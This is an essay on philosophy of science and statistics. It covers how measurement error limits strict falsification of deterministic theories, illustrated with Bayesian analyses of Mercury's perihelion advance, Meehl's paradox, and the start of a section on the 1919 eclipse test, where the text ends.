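# Measurement error, deterministic theories and the limits of falsification

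## What a deterministic theory predicts once readings have errors

Falsification is the refutation of a theory by an observation that contradicts it. The philosopher Karl Popper based his account of science on it in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), where a theory counts as scientific only if it rules out something that an observer could report. Given exact starting conditions, a deterministic theory predicts one exact value for each quantity. Newton's mechanics, for example, allows a planet only one position in the sky at midnight and rules out every other. But readings have errors, so an astronomer who measures that position ten times will usually get several different numbers, and most of them will differ from the predicted value even if the theory is true. Philosophers and statisticians disagree about how much of Popper's account still holds when readings vary in this way.

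If a theory implies a result and that result does not occur, the theory is false. "All swans are white" implies that the swan on this lake is white, so if it is black, the law is false, however many white swans people have counted elsewhere. In a real test, the theory rarely implies the result alone. It needs auxiliary assumptions about the instrument and the circumstances, so a failure shows only that the theory or at least one of those assumptions is false. Measurement error adds a separate difficulty, because the theory no longer implies a particular reading. A theory on which a ball takes 2.02 seconds to fall does not imply that a stopwatch will show 2.02, so a reading of 2.05 does not contradict it.

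### From one value to a curve

With some help, the theory can still supply a probability for each reading the stopwatch might show. Every reading is the true value plus an error. The theory puts the true value at $f$. The help comes from an error model, a probability distribution for the difference between the reading and the true value. Call its density $\varphi$, so that the area under $\varphi$ over any interval is the probability that the error lies there. To read $x$ when the true value is $f$, the instrument has to err by exactly $x - f$, and so

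$$p(x \mid \text{theory and error model}) = \varphi(x - f).$$

A deterministic theory and an error model together give probabilities to the possible readings. These probabilities form the predictive distribution, which is the error curve shifted so that zero error falls at $f$, the value the theory predicts.

The physicist Giulio D'Agostini (2020), in *The Gauss' Bayes Factor*, finds the same scheme in *Theoria motus*, Carl Friedrich Gauss's 1809 treatise on orbits. The numbers that define an orbit determine exactly where a planet should appear. What the observer records depends on that position only probabilistically, and all the scatter comes from this second step.

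The usual choice for $\varphi$ is the bell curve that Gauss derived there, now called the normal or Gaussian distribution. Its width is the standard deviation, written $\sigma$ (sigma), and with it the prediction becomes

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\; e^{-(x-f)^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

A ball dropped from 20 m with no air resistance, under gravity of 9.81 m/s², takes $\sqrt{2h/g}$ = 2.02 s to fall. If the stopwatch's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05 s, about 95% of readings should fall between 1.92 and 2.12 s. The probability density at 2.12 s, 2 standard deviations out, is 0.14 of its peak, and at 2.27 s, 5 standard deviations out, it is 0.000004 of its peak. The prediction therefore puts nearly all the probability close to 2.02 s, but it does not divide readings into permitted and forbidden ones.

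On a continuous scale, any single exact number has probability zero, including the theory's own 2.02. In *Testing Theories and the Foundations of Statistics*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes (1976) points out that scientists almost never expect a result to match a prediction exactly, and are content if the gap is small. Real stopwatches also round, so a reading stands for a small interval, which can have a probability above zero. If this stopwatch shows hundredths of a second, "2.02" has a probability of about 8% and "2.27" about 3 in 10 million.

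A better instrument narrows the peak. For a reading of 2.12 s, the relative density is 0.14 when sigma is 0.05 s, 0.000004 when it is 0.02 s, and about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ when it is 0.01 s. In the limit of zero sigma, the curve becomes a spike at 2.02 s, and any other reading would refute the theory, just as one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. For any sigma above zero, the density at 2.12 s is still positive, so the reading cannot strictly refute the theory.

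The starting conditions have errors too. If the height is uncertain by 0.1 m, or half a percent, the fall time is uncertain by a quarter of a percent, or 0.005 s, because it grows with the square root of the height. Independent normal errors combine by adding their variances (the squares of their standard deviations), so the total width is $\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.005^2} = 0.0502$ s, hardly more than the stopwatch error alone. If an electronic timer with a sigma of 0.001 s replaces the stopwatch, the total is 0.0051 s. Nearly all of that comes from the tape measure, so a better clock would barely narrow it. Tommaso Costa's *Evidence and Elimination* (2025) adds variances in the same way when a quantity inside a theory is uncertain. The method works here because a small error in the height stays small, but in some systems a small starting error grows with time until the prediction has no peak left.

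### Improbable and impossible

D'Agostini (2004), in *From Observations to Hypotheses*, distinguishes two sources of this spread. Some theories are probabilistic because their own laws give only chances. Others become probabilistic because we don't know the exact causes at work, and experimental error is one part of that ignorance. D'Agostini argues that the difference has no practical effect for someone predicting a reading, since in both cases the same cause can lead to different results.

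A Gaussian curve never touches zero, so every possible reading is compatible with a theory whose error model is Gaussian, and none can strictly falsify it. The statistician William Briggs argues more generally in his course notes, *Class 45*, that if a theory gives a result any probability above zero, however small, and that result occurs, the theory has not been falsified.

D'Agostini argues that an event with a probability of 3 in 10 million should not be treated as impossible. His example is a random-number generator that follows a Gaussian centred on 0 with a sigma of 1. The chance that it produces a number between 4 and 5 is about 3 in 100,000. If it is the only generator in the room and such a number appears, the number certainly came from it, however small that probability was. Similarly, an honest player can win the lottery even though winning is extremely improbable. A low probability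 also does not by itself make a result odd. A fair coin tossed a million times has a less than one in a thousand chance of giving exactly 500,000 heads, yet no other total is more likely.

André Martins (2020), also a Bayesian, is less strict in *Embracing undecidability*, treating a chance of one in $10^{100}$ as zero for anyone who is not a mathematician. The two positions are closer than they seem, because Martins is comparing two theories, one of which gives the observations a far higher probability than the other, whereas D'Agostini's lone generator has no competitor. A tiny probability counts against a theory when some other hypothesis makes the result less surprising. Rejecting a theory on that ground is practical refutation, and Popper, who saw that probability statements exclude nothing, proposed a rule for it. Strict falsification relies on logic alone, so it requires a probability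 of zero.

A reading falsifies a hypothesis only if the likelihood, the probability or probability density that the hypothesis gives to that reading, is zero. D'Agostini accepts that a zero likelihood rules out a theory, and so treats falsification as a special case of probabilistic reasoning, but adds that "zero is a very committing value". According to *Falsifiability of Isolated Spacetime Regions* (2019), an experiment can falsify a hypothesis if some outcome has probability zero when the hypothesis is true and a probability above zero when it is false. Without the second condition, the outcome could never occur. If both conditions hold and the outcome occurs, the probability of the hypothesis drops to zero, whatever it was before.

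### Theories that need no theory of error

Some predictions meet these conditions, and the simplest of them involve no measurement. Suppes (1974), in *The Structure of Theories and the Analysis of Data*, gives the example of a theory of human parenthood. Its axioms state that nobody is the parent of their own parent, and that everyone now living has exactly one male and one female parent. Checking the theory requires only classification, and a single counterexample would contradict it. Suppes calls such data "incorrigible", meaning only that investigators apply no theory of error to them. Investigators could doubt a birth record, but for normal purposes they agree not to.

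Suppes classifies theories by whether they are deterministic or probabilistic and by whether their users treat the data as exact or as liable to error.

| | Data taken as exact | Data taken as liable to error |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic theory | Human parenthood; Ptolemy's astronomy | Classical mechanics since Laplace; relativity |
| Probabilistic theory | Models of learning in which a subject presses one of two keys | Quantum mechanics |

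Of the theories in the first cell, only the parenthood theory properly belongs there. Ptolemy's *Almagest* fits a detailed mathematical theory to crude observations without explicitly accounting for their errors, and Suppes regards this as perhaps its greatest methodological failing. He adds that Newton's *Principia* contains no computation of a quantitative error term.

The two rows differ in whether the theory itself can account for a small discrepancy. A probabilistic theory can. If a learning model predicts that subjects will repeat a choice 71% of the time and they do so 71.5% of the time, chance variation in a finite number of trials accounts for the gap, with no need to suspect a recording error. A deterministic theory allows no such variation, so its users need a separate theory of measurement errors to tell whether a gap matters. This is D'Agostini's external probability as it arises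 in scientific practice, and it puts nearly all the classic tests of physical theory in the upper right-hand cell.

### How errors acquired a distribution

According to Stigler (2007), in *The Epic Story of Maximum Likelihood*, natural philosophers broadly agreed by the middle of the eighteenth century that an error curve should be symmetrical, with large errors rarer than small ones. They disagreed on the details, including whether there is a limit to how large an error can be. A numerical reading can strictly falsify a theory only if there is such a limit.

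The English mathematician Thomas Simpson thought errors had a limit. His letter *On the advantage of taking the mean of a number of observations*, read to the Royal Society on 10 April 1755, set out to prove what astronomers already assumed, that the average of several observations is better than one. The expanded version of 1757, *An Attempt to shew the Advantage, arising by Taking the Mean*, rests on two assumptions. The first is that nothing in the instrument constantly pushes the errors the same way, which excludes systematic error, the kind that all readings share and averaging does not reduce. The second is that all errors fall between "certain assignable limits". In Simpson's example, the limit is five seconds of arc, and the chances of errors from −5 to +5 seconds are in proportion to 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. A single observation then misses by more than two seconds a third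 of the time, and the mean of six does so about 3% of the time.

On this error model, an observation six seconds from the predicted place has probability zero. If errors really cannot exceed the limit, such an observation shows that the theory is false, without any need for a rival theory or an appeal to improbability. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli also assumed a limit on errors. According to the historian Oscar Sheynin's *Theory of Probability. A Historical Essay* (2018), Bernoulli used a semicircle or half-ellipse as his error curve and based its radius on a reasonable guess at the largest possible error.

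Other mathematicians were more interested in what happens to an average. Around 1770 Joseph-Louis Lagrange began with the simplest case imaginable, an instrument that is either right or wrong by one unit in either direction, and worked out the probability that the mean of $n$ observations is exactly right. From there Lagrange went on to continuous curves. In 1774 Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed the density $\frac{m}{2}e^{-m|x|}$, which falls away on both sides of zero and never arrives, as *On the history of nested intervals* (2015) records. Gauss reached the normal curve in 1809 by working backwards. Astronomers trusted the arithmetic mean, so Gauss assumed that the mean of the observations is the most probable value of the true quantity, and showed that only one error curve makes it so. He wrote it as

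$$\varphi(\Delta) = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\pi}}\; e^{-h^2\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the error and $h$ measures the precision of the observations: the larger $h$, the narrower the peak. In modern terms $\sigma = 1/(h\sqrt{2})$.

Gauss knew that his error formula was wrong in the tails. Real errors always lie within some limits, so the probability beyond those limits should be zero, but the formula always makes it positive. He thought this harmless in practice because the curve falls so fast, and added that nobody can fix the limits of error with absolute rigour, given the nature of the subject. That removes most of the apparent advantage of Simpson's bounded error model, which allows strict falsification only if we are certain of the bound. An observation outside the bound refutes the theory and the bound taken together, so an astronomer who is surer of the theory can conclude that the observer's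 errors were larger than usual that night.

The astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in 1886 that normally distributed errors were quite exceptional, as Sheynin reports in *Theory of Probability. An Elementary Treatise against a Historical Background* (2018). According to Martins, normal curves work best near the centre and fail first in the tails, where refutations happen. If the stopwatch errors instead follow a t-distribution with ten degrees of freedom, a bell curve with fatter tails, and the standard deviation stays at 0.05 s, the two curves are hard to tell apart near the peak. But at 2.27 s the relative density is 0.0004, compared with 0.000004 under the normal curve. Both calculations use the same theory of falling bodies and the same reading, so the difference comes from the error model. Martins concludes that a theory makes probabilistic predictions only in combination with an error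 model.

### Weighing one hypothesis against another

A reading seldom has probability zero under any serious theory, so Bayesians ask how much it shifts the odds between two theories. Gauss proved the rule for this by counting cases. Suppose there are 300 equally likely cases. Hypothesis H is true in 100 of them, and a certain event happens in 30 of those. A rival, H′, is true in the other 200, and the event happens in 20 of those. Before anyone looks, the odds on H against H′ are 100 to 200, or 1 to 2. Once the event has happened, only 50 cases remain, 30 with H and 20 with H′, so the odds are 3 to 2. The likelihood of the event is 30/100, or 0.3, under H and 20/200, or 0.1, under H′. The ratio of these likelihoods is 3, and multiplying the original odds of 1/2 by 3 gives the new odds of 3/2.

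Gauss stated the theorem only for hypotheses that start out equally probable, but D'Agostini shows that the proof already contains the general form. In modern notation, for a reading $x$, it is Bayes' theorem in odds form:

$$\frac{P(H \mid x)}{P(H' \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid H)}{p(x \mid H')} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(H')}.$$

The last fraction contains the prior probabilities, which the hypotheses have before the evidence is considered, and the left-hand side contains the posterior probabilities, which they have afterwards. The ratio of likelihoods between them is the Bayes factor. If a theory gives the reading a likelihood of zero and its rival gives it a nonzero probability, the theory's posterior odds are zero, whatever its prior. Otherwise, refutation is a matter of degree. Costa accordingly describes refutation as the limit of a gradual process in which a theory's standing against a rival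 collapses without any logical contradiction.

D'Agostini gives an example of how this differs from the common habit of counting sigmas. The number 3 has come from one of three generators, each equally likely beforehand: a Gaussian centred on 0 with sigma 1, a Gaussian centred on 3 with sigma 5, and an exponential distribution with mean 2. The reading is 3 sigma from the centre of the first, so a conventional significance test would exclude that generator at the 99.7% level. The Bayes factors against it are 18 relative to the second generator and 25 relative to the third, which leave it a probability of 2.3%. That is low, but several times higher than the 0.3% that people tend to infer from such a test. The second generator is centred exactly on the reading, yet it is favoured over the first by only a factor of 18 because it spreads its probability so widely.

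One reading of the falling ball can give only limited evidence against the ordinary theory. Suppose the stopwatch shows 2.27 s and a rival deterministic theory, with the same normal error model, predicts exactly that. The rival's Bayes factor against the ordinary theory is about 270,000, the highest any rival with that error model can reach. Someone who began by thinking the rival a million times less probable should still favour the ordinary theory by roughly 4 to 1. With the fatter-tailed error model, the highest possible factor is about 2,400, and the odds stay above 400 to 1. An experimenter who does not know which error model is right can get some help from the data. Gauss, in a later paper on the precision of observations, compared two possible values of $h$ by the probabilities they give to the same set of errors. But such a comparison needs many readings, and it is least informative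 about the far tails, where hardly any readings fall.

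## Mercury's orbit: an exact prediction against an adjustable one

Mercury moves in an ellipse, and the point of its orbit closest to the Sun, the perihelion, moves forward slightly with each orbit. Measured from Earth, it advances by 5,599 arc-seconds per century, about a degree and a half. A slow change in the direction of the Earth's axis accounts for 5,025 arc-seconds, because it shifts the direction from which astronomers measure, and the pull of the other planets accounts for another 531. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier announced that the known causes did not explain the whole advance. *Was Einstein Right?* (2014) gives a modern figure of 42.98 arc-seconds per century for the remainder. Newton's theory, applied to the known bodies, predicts no remainder.

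Le Verrier had met a similar problem with Uranus, which strayed from its predicted path. He and the English astronomer John Couch Adams both concluded that an unseen planet was pulling on it. In 1846 Johann Galle, at the Berlin Observatory, looked where Le Verrier suggested and found Neptune. An unseen planet inside Mercury's orbit seemed a natural explanation for Mercury's motion too, and astronomers named it Vulcan. Some reported seeing it, but nobody could confirm the sightings. Others suggested that there was a ring of matter around the Sun, or that the Sun was slightly flattened at the poles. In 1895 Newcomb tried altering the law of gravity. Newton's force falls off as the distance to the power 2, and Newcomb changed the power to 2 + ε. A power of about 2.00000016 yields the missing 43 arc-seconds.

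Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, point out that each of these proposals contained a number that its supporters could set to match Mercury, such as Vulcan's mass, the amount of flattening or Newcomb's ε. Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity, published in 1915, has no such number. It gives the extra advance per orbit, in radians, as

$$\frac{6\pi G M}{a(1-e^2)c^2},$$

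where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ the Sun's mass, $c$ the speed of light, and $a$ and $e$ the size and elongation of Mercury's orbit. Astronomers already knew all of these. The formula gives 0.1035 arc-seconds per orbit, and Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which makes 43.

### Two densities for one reading

In 1921 Charles Lane Poor, a Columbia University astronomer who rejected relativity and favoured the ring of matter, published a value of 41.6 ± 1.4 arc-seconds per century for the unexplained advance. Jefferys and Berger use that figure to work out what a Bayesian of the early 1920s should have concluded. They assume that the errors are normal and that the 1.4 is a probable error, an older measure of spread chosen so that half of all errors are smaller than it. Dividing by 0.6745 gives a standard deviation of 2.08, which they round to 2.0.

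Poor gave Einstein's prediction as 42.9. The reading is 1.3 below it, so its density under Einstein's theory is

$$\frac{1}{2.0\sqrt{2\pi}}\; e^{-1.3^2/(2\times 2.0^2)} = 0.16.$$

A reading of exactly 42.9 would have had a density of 0.20, so the theory did nearly as well as it could.

The adjustable Newtonian theory is harder to score because it predicts no specific value. Jefferys and Berger had to decide which values someone would have expected before seeing the data. Newton's law worked very well, so smaller departures from it were more believable, and zero was the most believable. An extra advance of 100 arc-seconds was hardly possible, since whatever caused it would have disturbed Venus, the Earth and Mars enough for astronomers of the 1920s to notice. They therefore gave the true extra advance a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 50. Measurement error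 raises the standard deviation of the observed advance slightly, to $\sqrt{50^2 + 2^2} = 50.04$, and the density at 41.6 is 0.0056. Dividing the density of 0.16 under Einstein's theory by this gives a Bayes factor of 28.6 in Einstein's favour.

The reading is compatible with both theories. It lies 0.65 standard deviations from the centre of Einstein's curve and 0.83 from the centre of the Newtonian one, so these distances barely distinguish them. The difference comes from the widths of the curves, as it did with D'Agostini's generators. A theory that allows for anything between −100 and +100 puts little probability near 41.6. Similarly, if a friend's coin comes up heads five times in a row, it could still be fair, but the hypothesis that it has two heads gains a factor of 32, because that hypothesis predicts heads every time and a single tail would have refuted it. The evidence from Mercury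 was slightly weaker than the evidence from those five tosses.

In *A mathematical framework for falsifiability* (2015), physicist Ilya Nemenman argues from this that scientists need no separate rule that theories must be falsifiable. His extreme case is a theory equally compatible with every possible result. Because it has to divide its probability among all of them, a theory that rules some results out and fits the rest overtakes it as experiments accumulate, unless the unfalsifiable theory starts with astronomically high prior odds. Nemenman concedes that the same arithmetic can reject a true theory that happens to be unfalsifiable.

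### How much depends on the 50

The 50 is the weak point of the calculation. Jefferys and Berger call the choice rather arbitrary and then check what happens when it changes. Repeating their calculation with other widths gives these results:

| Standard deviation assumed for the adjustable term | Bayes factor in Einstein's favour |
|---|---|
| 10 | 17,000 |
| 25 | 40 |
| 41.5 | 27.8 |
| 50 | 28.6 |
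| 100 | 44 |

A narrow curve puts 41.6 far out in its tail, and a wide one spreads the probability thinly everywhere. The normal curve centred on zero that most favours the Newtonian side has a width close to the reading itself, and even then the factor against that side is 27.76.

Jefferys and Berger also drop the assumption that the curve is normal. They require only that it is symmetrical about zero and falls off on both sides, and show that the factor is still at least 15. Any such curve is a mixture of flat distributions centred on zero, so the choice most favourable to the adjustable theory is a single flat distribution that ends just beyond the reading. Here it runs from about −46 to +46. It gives no probability to larger values, but it must still cover everything between −41.6 and 41.6.

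The symmetry assumption is open to objection. Newcomb's ε could have either sign, but an inner planet, a ring or a flattened Sun could only push Mercury's perihelion forward. A fair curve for those theories puts all its probability on the positive side, which doubles the density at 41.6 and halves the Bayes factors, to about 14 for the width of 50 and 7.5 for the worst case. This doesn't contradict Jefferys and Berger, who limit the symmetry condition to theories that allow both signs, but it weakens the result for the proposals that astronomers took most seriously. A curve centred on 41.6 would raise the density there further, and could even give a higher density than Einstein's theory does (0.20 against 0.16), but nobody could have drawn that curve before seeing the reading.

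These numbers are modest. Suppose an astronomer in 1921 thought that Newton's law, with some overlooked cause acting on Mercury, was 1,000 times more probable than Einstein's theory. Poor's reading would lower those odds to 35 to 1, still in Newton's favor.

### Newton without an adjustable term

The original theory, Newton's law with only the known bodies, predicts zero as exactly as Einstein's predicts 42.9. The reading is 41.6/2.0 = 20.8 standard deviations from that prediction, and the likelihood ratio in Einstein's favour is

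$$e^{(20.8^2 - 0.65^2)/2} \approx 10^{94}.$$

This is a practical refutation if anything is, but not a strict one, because the density at 41.6 is about $2 \times 10^{-95}$, not zero. The 94 zeros after the decimal point can't be taken literally, because they depend on the error model. The unrounded sigma of 2.08 gives 87 zeros, and the fatter-tailed error model from the falling-ball example gives a ratio of about 3 billion.

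Costa treats refutation as a theory's collapse relative to a rival, so a failed prediction on its own is only an anomaly. A theory and its auxiliary assumptions compete as one package. A new assumption helps the package if it raises the probability of the data, but hurts it if it works only after fine adjustment, because the package has then spread its probability over all the settings that would not have worked. Costa illustrates this with Neptune and Mercury.

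For Neptune, Costa follows a reconstruction by the physicist Edwin Jaynes. The departures of Uranus from its predicted path are either pure measurement error or error plus the pull of an unseen planet of unknown strength. The Bayes factor for the planet is

$$B = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\lambda}}\; \exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,\frac{z^2}{2}\right).$$

Here $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the departures, taken together, follow the pattern that such a planet would cause. The quantity $\lambda$ compares the range of pulls thought possible beforehand with the size of the measurement errors. The first part of the formula lowers the support for the planet when that range is wide, and the second raises it when the departures fit the pattern. With $\lambda$ = 100, a match of $z$ = 5 gives about 24,000 to 1 in favour of the planet, while $z$ = 1 gives about 6 to 1 against it.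 Costa says that the real factor for Uranus was so large that the planet was virtually certain before Galle saw it, but gives no figure.

The formula works for Mercury too. Poor's single reading has $z$ = 20.8, and a prior width of 50 makes $\lambda$ = 625, so the data favor a model with some adjustable term over one with no such term by a factor of about $10^{92}$. The Neptune argument is limited because this factor measures how badly pure error explains the data but doesn't identify the right alternative. The case for something other than error was equally good for Uranus and Mercury, but the explanation was an undiscovered planet for Uranus and a new theory of gravity for Mercury.

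Costa therefore adds the evidence against Vulcan to the analysis of Mercury. Costa takes the reading as 43 with a sigma of 0.5 and gives Vulcan's effect a normal distribution of width 20. This favors general relativity by a factor of 400. Costa then treats the decades of unsuccessful searches as a second measurement of Vulcan's effect, with a result of zero and a sigma of 5. This shrinks the width from 20 to 4.85, puts 43 nearly 9 standard deviations from the center, and raises the factor to almost $10^{18}$. Costa concludes that prior odds no longer matter unless they are absurd.

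The history fits the thesis well in one respect. Newton's theory survived the anomaly for 56 years, until a rival theory predicted it in 1915. The factor of almost $10^{18}$ is much less secure. It depends on how a normal curve behaves 9 standard deviations out, and the sigma of 5 for the searches is Costa's own choice. With a sigma of 10, the factor would fall to about 2 million. Jefferys and Berger's 28.6, by contrast, barely changes when their main assumption does.

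The evidence also rules out Vulcan, but that alone does not rule out Newton's theory. Costa writes that no permissible auxiliary assumption could rescue the Newtonian model, but astronomers had to eliminate the candidates one at a time. In 1921 Harold Jeffreys, later a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, answered Poor by arguing that there was too little matter near the Sun for a ring to explain Mercury's orbit. A flattened Sun remained a possible explanation for decades. If an unknown cause can count as a rival, every theory always has one, so requiring a rival before rejecting a theory adds very little. Well before Einstein, astronomers had given up on explaining the orbit with Newton's law and the known bodies alone. The eclipse of 1919 bears on whether they could have rejected a model with no alternative in view.

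### Agreement that is too good

The idea of a flattened Sun returned in the 1960s. The physicists Carl Brans and Robert Dicke had proposed a theory of gravity that predicted an advance of only about 39 arc-seconds per century. Dicke concluded from measurements of the Sun's disk that the Sun was flattened enough to add 4 more through Newtonian attraction. If so, the total would be 47 for general relativity, which is too high, and 43 for the Brans–Dicke theory.

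Dicke also took the almost exact agreement between Einstein's 43 arc-seconds and the astronomers' figure as weak evidence against Einstein, a conclusion that the philosopher Jon Dorling reports and defends in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982). The 43 is a small remainder left after subtracting more than 5,500 arc-seconds of other effects, so an error of one part in a thousand in the subtraction would shift it by more than 5. Astronomers had previously revised similar figures by amounts equivalent to several arc-seconds here. Dicke thought that a revision was bound to come, and that neglected effects such as the Sun's flattening would bring the figure down towards 39. If so, a theory that agreed with the unrevised figure would disagree with the revised one.

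Dorling shows that Bayes' theorem allows this. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the official figure is as accurate as astronomers claim. If it is, it agrees with general relativity when that theory is true and cannot do so when Brans–Dicke is true. If it isn't, and the error is several arc-seconds, then it should miss the prediction of a true general relativity, so let agreement have a probability of only 5%. If Brans–Dicke is true, the neglected flattening pushes the official figure up towards 43, so let agreement with Einstein have a probability of 30%. Then the probability of the agreement is

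- 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145 if general relativity is true
- 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 if Brans–Dicke is true

and the odds on general relativity fall by almost half. With these numbers the effect disappears once the chance that the figure is accurate reaches 20%. At 50%, the agreement favours Einstein by 3.5 to 1.

This result requires more than distrust of the astronomers. If their errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, however wide, a reading equal to the prediction would always favour the theory that made it. Dicke needed an error model in which an error of several arc-seconds was more likely than a small one. Dorling gives a more extreme example from research on extrasensory perception. If a subject correctly guessed a thousand playing cards in a row, impartial judges would suspect cheating, since even believers in the effect expect it to be weak and erratic.

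Physicists later abandoned the Brans–Dicke theory because of laser measurements of the distance to the Moon. Dorling rightly says that this doesn't affect the logic of Dicke's argument. But the argument's premise, that the official figure was wrong by several arc-seconds, turned out to be false.

### A narrower peak

Radar measurements of the distance to Mercury were the first to improve the figure. By 1991 they gave an extra advance of 43.13 arc-seconds per century with a standard error of 0.14, according to *Radio Science Investigation on a Mercury Orbiter Mission*, which also cites a similar 1993 result with an error of 0.052. These results ruled out a revision of several arc-seconds in the measured advance. They did not settle how much of the advance came from the Sun's shape, because the steady advance is a sum of effects, and a flatter Sun with a smaller relativistic effect could produce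 the same total.

NASA's MESSENGER spacecraft, which orbited Mercury, let astronomers separate the effect of general relativity on the planet's orbit from that of the Sun's flattening. General relativity also predicts a small wobble in the perihelion within each orbit, of up to 0.08 arc-seconds. This shifts the planet by as much as 22.6 km, and radio ranging is accurate to about a metre. The Sun's flattening causes a wobble too, but it is at least thousands of times smaller and out of phase with the relativistic one. Park, Folkner and colleagues (2017), in *Precession of Mercury's Perihelion from Ranging to the MESSENGER Spacecraft*, used this difference, together with an earlier measurement from the Cassini spacecraft of how strongly mass curves space. They found that the Sun's flattening contributes about 0.03 arc-seconds per century to the precession, whereas Dicke had needed it to contribute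 4.

The team first used the radio signal's frequency shifts to find the spacecraft's path around Mercury, then converted each measured distance to the spacecraft into a distance to the planet's centre. They fitted the orbits of all the planets at once, along with the Sun's flattening and a quantity called β, which equals 1 in general relativity. They found that β − 1 is $(-2.7 \pm 3.9) \times 10^{-5}$, which is consistent with zero. To check for errors common to the whole data set, they split the data into two periods and got nearly the same answer from each. They then simulated the fitted solar system over 2,000 years and calculated the total rate at which Mercury's perihelion advances, 575.3100 ± 0.0015 arc-seconds per century, of which relativity accounts for about 43.

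The fitted β is 0.7 standard deviations from Einstein's value, and Poor's reading was 0.65 from Einstein's prediction. The two distances are similar, but the peak for the fitted β is more than a thousand times narrower. The table below shows the effect of the narrower peak, taking the quoted errors at face value. The last column assumes that the reading is exactly 42.98 and that the rival is the Newtonian theory with an adjustable term of width 50.

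| Measurement | Sigma, arc-seconds per century | A miss of 0.5 would be | Bayes factor for exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, 1921 | 2.0 | 0.25 sigma | 36 |
| Radar, 1991 | 0.14 | 3.6 sigma | 520 |
| MESSENGER, 2017 | 0.0015 | 330 sigma | 48,000 |
| BepiColombo, expected | 0.0001 | 5,000 sigma | 720,000 |

If the true advance had been half an arc-second away from Einstein's value, Poor could not have noticed, but MESSENGER's data would have shown the misfit clearly. A theory that passes the more precise test gains support in proportion to the added risk of failing it. Smaller measurement error also requires a more precise prediction. Poor could ignore the 0.03 arc-seconds from the Sun's flattening, but that is 20 times MESSENGER's error, so an exact prediction of the total now needs an auxiliary figure for the Sun's shape. The falling-ball prediction likewise depended on the tape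 measure once the clock was good enough.

The last row is a forecast from *Observational tests of asymptotically flat R^2 spacetimes* (2024). BepiColombo, a joint mission of the European Space Agency (ESA) and its Japanese counterpart, entered orbit around Mercury on 21 November 2026, although a software glitch cut the engine burn short. Its two orbiters are due to separate on 9 December (ESA, *BepiColombo safely in Mercury orbit despite unexpected challenge*). Routine science is due to start in April 2027 (ESA, *BepiColombo*), so there is no new perihelion value yet. The mission's radio experiment will test general relativity, but *Post-Newtonian accelerations of a Mercury orbiter* (2026), part of the preparatory work, already assumes the theory when it computes the forces on the spacecraft, on the ground that earlier experiments leave so little room for anything else.

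### Meehl's paradox

The psychologist Paul Meehl pointed out in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967) that better instruments typically put physical theories to a harder test but usually have the opposite effect in psychology. Physical theories typically predict a number, so greater precision narrows the range of results consistent with them. Psychological theories usually predict only that one group will score higher than another, or that two things are correlated. Researchers test such a theory by trying to reject the null hypothesis that there is no difference or correlation, and they count a rejection in the predicted direction as support. More precision makes the null hypothesis easier to reject, and so makes the theory easier to confirm.

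Meehl's argument depends on the claim that the null hypothesis is practically always false in psychology. For example, children's speed at naming colours will almost certainly be related to their father's religion by some tiny amount, through social class, vocabulary and many other factors. In data on more than 55,000 high-school seniors in Minnesota, Meehl and David Lykken found statistically significant relationships between 91% of the pairs among 45 miscellaneous variables, including birth order, club membership and interest in woodworking. A precise enough study will therefore nearly always find a difference, and if a theory with no merit predicts the direction of that difference, the prediction has about an even chance of being right.

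Einstein's theory predicts 42.98 arc-seconds per century of otherwise unexplained forward motion in Mercury's perihelion, while a vaguer theory might predict only that there is some. Suppose the true remainder had been 0.5 arc-seconds. Poor's reading would probably have been too uncertain to confirm the vaguer theory, since 0.5 is a quarter of his sigma. MESSENGER would have confirmed it at more than 300 sigma and refuted Einstein's. Meehl (1990) described this difference by saying that researchers use significance tests to attack the theory itself in physics, but the theory's denial in "soft" psychology.

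The statistician Andrew Gelman admits in *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026) that he had read Meehl's paper many times before noticing this point. He trained in physics and was used to testing the model he cared about until it broke. He doesn't advise psychologists to invent exact theories, since any exact theory of human behaviour would be a gross oversimplification. He would rather they build the best models they can and replace them as data accumulate. One commenter on the post objected that Meehl overstates the contrast. A prediction that a correlation is positive does face a harder test with more data if the true correlation is negative. Predictions in physics are also ranges, because they depend on measured constants, so what matters is how much a prediction excludes. Swoyer (1975) likewise notes that theories in physics do not have to predict exact values.

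The adjustable Newtonian theory supports this, since it belongs to physics but excludes very little. Its density at Poor's reading is 0.0056 whether sigma is 2.0 or 0.0015, because its width comes almost entirely from the adjustable term. A better instrument therefore doesn't strengthen its case against Einstein's theory, which can gain or lose enormously from the added precision. It strengthens the Newtonian theory's case only against the claim that the remainder is exactly zero. Meehl's paradox appears when researchers make only this second kind of comparison, testing a vague theory against a null hypothesis that nobody believes.

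## The 1919 eclipse: deciding how large a misfit counts as refutation

General relativity also made an exact prediction of how much mass bends light. A star whose light just grazes the Sun should appear 1.75 arc-seconds further from the Sun's centre than it really is, and for other stars the shift shrinks in inverse proportion to their distance from that centre. Stars that appear close to the Sun are visible only during a total eclipse, and two British expeditions set out to photograph them during the eclipse of 1919.

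The rival figure was half as large, 0.87 arc-seconds. Einstein had calculated it in 1911, before he finished general relativity, from the principle that all masses fall at the same rate. The other half of general relativity's figure comes from the way the Sun's mass curves spacetime. According to Physics Today's *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse*, the German astronomer Johann Georg von Soldner had published a similar value in 1804 using only Newtonian physics. Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington, the astronomers who led the work, called 0.87 the Newtonian prediction. It needs the auxiliary assumption that gravity acts on light as it does on matter. If gravity doesn't act on light, Newton's theory predicts no bending, so they counted zero as a third possibility. None of the three predictions has an adjustable number, so the comparison is simpler than it was for Mercury's orbit, because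 nobody has to guess how widely to spread a theory's probability over possible values.

### Three telescopes

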